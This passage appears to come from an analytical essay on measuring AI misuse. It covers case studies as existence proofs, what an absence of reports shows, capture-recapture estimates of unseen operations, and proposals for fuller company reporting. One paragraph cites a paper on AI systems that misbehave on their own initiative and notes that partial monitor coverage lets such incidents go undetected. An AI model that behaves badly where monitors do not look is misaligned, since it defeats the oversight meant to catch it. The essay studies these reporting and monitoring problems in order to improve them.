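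A case more dramatic than any reported before might mean that operations in general are getting worse, that there are more of them, or that investigators looked harder. The worst of 1,000 operations will usually be more dramatic than the worst of 10, even if the typical operation is the same.

A case is much better evidence that something is possible. One confirmed break-in by an agent refutes the claim that agents can't break into real networks, no matter why the company chose to publish it. Gupta and colleagues make a similar distinction about red teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from a model. They consider red teaming valuable for existence proofs but insufficient for deciding whether a model systematically helps non-experts. In the formula, an existence proof shows that the success rate with AI is above zero, but not that the rate without AI was zero.

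### When no cases appear

Whether any cases are published depends on how many operations there were and how likely each was to become public. If each operation has a 30 percent chance of becoming public, a year without a published case is good evidence that there were fewer than about ten, because ten would all stay hidden only 3 percent of the time. If the chance is 1 percent, a year without a case is compatible with almost 300 operations. An AI company has close to zero chance of reporting operations that use privately run open-weight models, so the absence of company reports is almost no evidence about how many of these there were.

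Partial monitoring weakens the evidence in the same way. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper about AI systems that misbehave on their own initiative, notes that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. At that coverage, even monitors that detect every incident in the samples they check have about an 11 percent chance of missing all ten of ten separate incidents.

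An absence of harm can be more informative than an absence of case studies, because victims may notice an attack whichever model the attacker used. Murray, Barrett and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk of one, but that limit isn't very low. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, ten years without an attack would be compatible with a chance of up to 26 percent a year. If models had been good enough to help for only the last two of those years, the limit for the period with AI would be 78 percent a year. The limit would also apply only to attacks that happened, and would reveal little about people still preparing one.

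### Estimating unseen operations from two lists

Criminologists call the crimes missing from official records the "dark figure", and *Deviant Machines* applies the term to AI companies' disclosures. One way to estimate the dark figure is to compare two incomplete lists.

Suppose company A finds 40 operations, company B finds 30, and six are on both lists. Company B has found six of company A's 40, or 15 percent. If it finds 15 percent of all operations, its 30 must come from a total of 200. The general formula is:

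total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists

Here that gives 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. The companies have seen 64 different operations between them, so 136 remain unseen.

Public health researchers use this method, known as capture-recapture, to count deaths and illnesses that official records miss. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions. Being on one list must not affect a case's chance of being on the other. Researchers must be able to match cases between the lists correctly. Every case must have the same chance of being found. The population must not change while the lists are being compiled.

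AI companies break the independence condition when they share tips. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement, signed in March 2025, under which Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI can exchange information about threat actors and technical indicators. Suppose company A tells company B about ten operations that B had missed, and B then finds them on its own service. B's list grows from 30 to 40 and the overlap from six to 16. The formula now gives 40 × 40 / 16 = 100, half the earlier estimate, even though the companies know more than before.

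Official records can have the same problem. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study, gives the example of a death at work that the police and labour inspectors already know about. The doctor who examines the body has probably heard from them, and so is more likely to record the death as work-related. The lists then overlap too much, so the estimate is too low.

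The estimate can also be too high, because many actors may use only one company's model and so can't appear on the other company's list. If the overlap fell from six to two for this reason, the estimate would rise from 200 to 600.

Companies could correct for tips by recording how they first learned of each case. In the example, leaving out the ten tipped cases would bring the estimate back to 200. Companies could also add a third list, such as operations that security firms discover from the victims' side. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies based on health records, explains that checking whether two sources depend on each other requires at least a third. It recommends using three or more sources, but found only one study that had used three.

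Many entries in an incident database also can't be matched with confidence to a company's cases. Allmendinger and colleagues found no responsible AI company or other organisation named in the public record for 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of malicious use, about 45 percent. Missed matches make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

Some operations are also more likely to be found than others. Careful actors tend to escape every list, so the estimate leaves many of them out. Whether an operation is listed also depends on whose model it used. AI Imperative 2030's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies and found that 60 percent of the American companies, but none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information about new risks involving their products. An estimate based on American companies' lists would therefore be a poor guide to misuse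 of Chinese models.

With the lists available now, a figure like 200 would be a rough estimate of how many operations both companies had some chance of catching.

### What a more informative report would contain

AI companies could supply much of the missing information without revealing how they detect misuse. The table shows invented entries for one company's annual report on hacking.

| Item | Invented entry | What it would tell readers |
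|---|---|---|
| Numbers investigated | 2,000 accounts investigated, 900 banned, 62 described | How selective the case studies are |
| Selection rule | The 12 highest-risk cases and 50 chosen at random | Which cases can stand for the rest |
| Failures | 40 banned users broke into a network, 500 did not, 360 unknown | A range for the success rate |
| Refusals | The model refused 30 percent of harmful requests, and half of those users tried again | How much the safeguards got in the way |
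| Time and skill | Six hours with AI, 30 to 80 by hand, because the actor already had similar tools | A reasoned guess at the counterfactual |
| Outside review | An independent investigator read the logs of ten cases and disputed AI's role in two | How far to trust the company's judgement |

Even the large number of unknown outcomes would be useful to report. In this example, the success rate per banned user is between 4 percent, if all 360 unknown outcomes were failures, and 44 percent, if all were successes. Readers could see that the company's logs were not enough and that the company needed information from victims.

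The random cases would probably be the most valuable addition. If reviewers judged that AI had made a decisive difference in five of the 50, the share among all 900 banned accounts would probably be between 3 and 22 percent. That range is wide, but hand-picked cases could not provide one, however many there were. The company should also fix its selection rule before the year begins, so that it cannot choose whichever rule produces the most flattering report. Gupta and colleagues similarly recommend setting thresholds for uplift studies in advance.

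Some of these figures already exist. According to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic's transparency page gives the number of accounts banned for breaking its usage policy and the number of appeals. These totals would be far more useful as denominators if Anthropic broke them down by type of misuse.

In the RAND trial's report, Aguirre and colleagues recommend steps that one company could not take alone. They call for AI companies and security investigators to build a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. The database would combine AI companies' records with victims' records, which would fill two columns of the source table but would not supply the counterfactual. Aguirre and colleagues also want regulators to require developers to report how much uplift their models might provide, and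 researchers to agree on standard tests so that the reported figures would be comparable.

Other proposals focus on incidents. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues for a legally mandated system covering AI models after their release. Trout and colleagues would make disclosure compulsory for severe incidents and add a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, the American standards agency, based on the system pilots and others use to report aviation safety problems to NASA. Such a database could reveal new methods of misuse early, but it wouldn't provide a denominator for calculating rates. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns against using its voluntary reports to estimate how often problems occur or whether they are increasing.

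*Deviant Machines* calls for counting contained cases as well as failures. For misuse, this would mean counting the operations that safeguards stopped early. Without that count, a year in which safeguards stopped 90 percent of operations could look the same as a year in which few people tried.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the large AI companies, is warier of compulsory reporting. It argues that broad definitions would give officials too many trivial reports to handle, and that companies will share less with one another if sharing can create a legal duty to report. Its members would have to follow these rules and so have an interest in keeping them narrow, but both problems are real. Neither is a strong objection to publishing yearly totals, which don't require officials to handle each incident separately.

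When companies publish misuse totals voluntarily, the one that counts most thoroughly will appear to have the most misuse, and its competitors can use the figures against it. A rule requiring every large developer to publish the same counts, over the same period and with the same definitions, would reduce that disadvantage.
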